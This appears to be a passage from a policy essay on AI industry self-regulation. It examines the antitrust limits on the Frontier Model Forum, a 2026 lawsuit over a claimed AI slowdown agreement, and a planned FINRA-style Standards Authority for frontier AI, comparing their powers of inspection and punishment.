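American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to hold back a dangerous model, but if six companies agree to hold back theirs, their customers have less choice, and a court might find the agreement illegal even if the companies cared only about safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

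Punishing members adds to the antitrust risk. In 1941 the US Supreme Court condemned an association of dress designers and manufacturers that had organised a boycott of shops selling copied designs, partly because the association ran its own tribunals to punish offenders. The Forum faces much less risk when it publishes advice that each company can follow or ignore.

Companies have little official guidance on which kinds of cooperation with competitors antitrust law allows. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, submitted comments on new guidelines, noting that some technology companies wanted guidance on AI. It quoted Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, who called for "clear rules" to separate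 harmful collusion from useful cooperation. A few weeks later, Meserole made a narrower request to Congress, mainly about security information.

The risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Their central claim was that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

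The Forum is not among the four defendants, and it is unclear whether the complaint mentions it. The defendants include SpaceXAI, which is not a member, but not the members Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so the case seems to concern the leaders' public statements more than the Forum's meetings. Still, antitrust plaintiffs often point to trade associations as places where competitors could have secretly reached an agreement, so the subscribers' lawyers might have reason to examine the Forum.

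Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiver would let competitors discuss a joint delay more openly, but one that was too broad could also protect agreements aimed more at profit than safety.

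Antitrust law explains only part of the Forum's weakness. The members probably also never wanted it to have much power over them. The law gives them a strong reason not to agree on release dates or fine each other for launching too early. But they could require each member to keep its safety framework up to date, or to state publicly whether it uses the jailbreak ratings, with much less legal risk, because each company would still decide for itself what to sell and when. The Forum already requires applicants to publish safety guidelines, so it evidently considers some conditions of this kind lawful.

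### The planned Standards Authority

The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

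The White House's draft order for a similar body stalled. The fullest account of the delay, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

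OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The authority would set rules for testing, incident reports and auditors, and would turn the companies' earlier voluntary safety promises into specific standards. In September the working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how to divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The Center already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

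The three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and had been a partner at the investment firm a16z. 李 lists others the group had discussed for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not contacted everyone on the list. It seems not to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members since then.

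Zuckerberg's opposition makes Meta's absence easy to understand. The planners also expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations. The authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough, but it is hard to see how a private organisation could impose standards on a company that refused to join. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers, who might have little say in the rules.

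Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has given a public reason for its absence. The White House had asked only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards, which may be the whole explanation. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so each may expect the company it invested in to look after some of its interests. The planners had not yet decided who could become a member, so both might still join.

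It is also unclear how the authority would work with the Forum. Their subjects overlap, since the Forum has already published guidance on outside assessments and incident reporting. Meserole had preferred existing channels to new institutions for sharing information, but three of the Forum's founders planned a new institution for standards. They may have thought that the Forum was unsuited to enforcing standards, or that its board, on which Meta has a seat, would never agree to try.

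### How the three compare

The table compares the Forum with the planned authority and FINRA. The authority's column is based on the September 2026 reports, and the plans could change before any launch.

| | The Forum | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Private non-profit that companies join by choice | Private organisation without government oversight | Federal securities law, with supervision by the SEC |
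| Outside directors | None among the six directors in December 2025 | Not announced | Must outnumber industry representatives |
| Power to inspect | None published | May run its own tests; no announced right to demand access | Can examine firms and demand records and testimony |
| Power to punish | None published | Not announced | Can fine, suspend or expel firms |

FINRA's power comes from the law. A brokerage firm that deals with the American public generally has to belong to it, so expulsion can put the firm out of business. SEC supervision also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust suits over its rules. Hassabis's proposal would have given AI companies a similar reason to obey, because they would eventually have needed to take part to deploy their models in the United States. The authority cannot make participation a condition of deployment without a law or government order.

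The authority could instead ask companies to sign contracts accepting audits and penalties. Courts could enforce these contracts, which would make them an improvement on the Forum's voluntary guidance. But a company could refuse to sign, or leave when the rules became expensive. If the authority punished companies for releasing products too soon, it would also face the antitrust problem that the Forum has avoided.

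Outside inspection is difficult to arrange even with a company's cooperation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, outside testers get access to models at each company's discretion, one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The Council compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using only money from outside the industry to pay for writing the safety specifications.

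### Is a forum without penalties useful?

The main argument against letting the Forum penalize its members is that companies will speak more openly without that threat. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum warned that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. A company that finds a weakness in its own model is less likely to warn rivals, whose models may have the same problem, if the warning could lead to an investigation.

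Aviation has a similar arrangement. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them. But the regulator still inspects airlines and can ground their planes, so the example supports separating confidential reporting from enforcement, not going without enforcement.

The Forum made much the same distinction in its brief between information sharing, a continuing exchange that depends on trust, and incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority that is usually required by law. It wanted governments to ensure that sharing information did not automatically trigger incident reporting. The planned authority could therefore handle the reporting rules while the Forum remained a place for confidential warnings, if companies trusted the two to stay separate.

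The opposing view is that a voluntary organisation lets companies claim oversight they do not face. 李 cites a person who had worked on Forum matters and doubted that such organisations really solve the problems of AI governance. The person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern. The remark was about the Standards Authority, but it applies at least as well to the Forum, which has less authority than its members now have in mind.

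The launch of the jailbreak framework supports the critics' case. Heck called it a great example of how the industry can work together to "ensure AI is deployed safely and securely". The framework can help a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it cannot ensure that the company fixes any. The Forum was more careful and called version 1.0 "preliminary". Legislators who heard only Heck's description could easily think that the Forum checks what its members do.

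The American nuclear industry has shown that a private organisation can put pressure on its members while keeping its findings confidential. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects and grades each plant and keeps the inspection reports confidential. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. If this pressure fails, a federal regulator can shut down a dangerous plant. The Forum offers its members similar confidentiality, but it has never announced an inspection or a grade.
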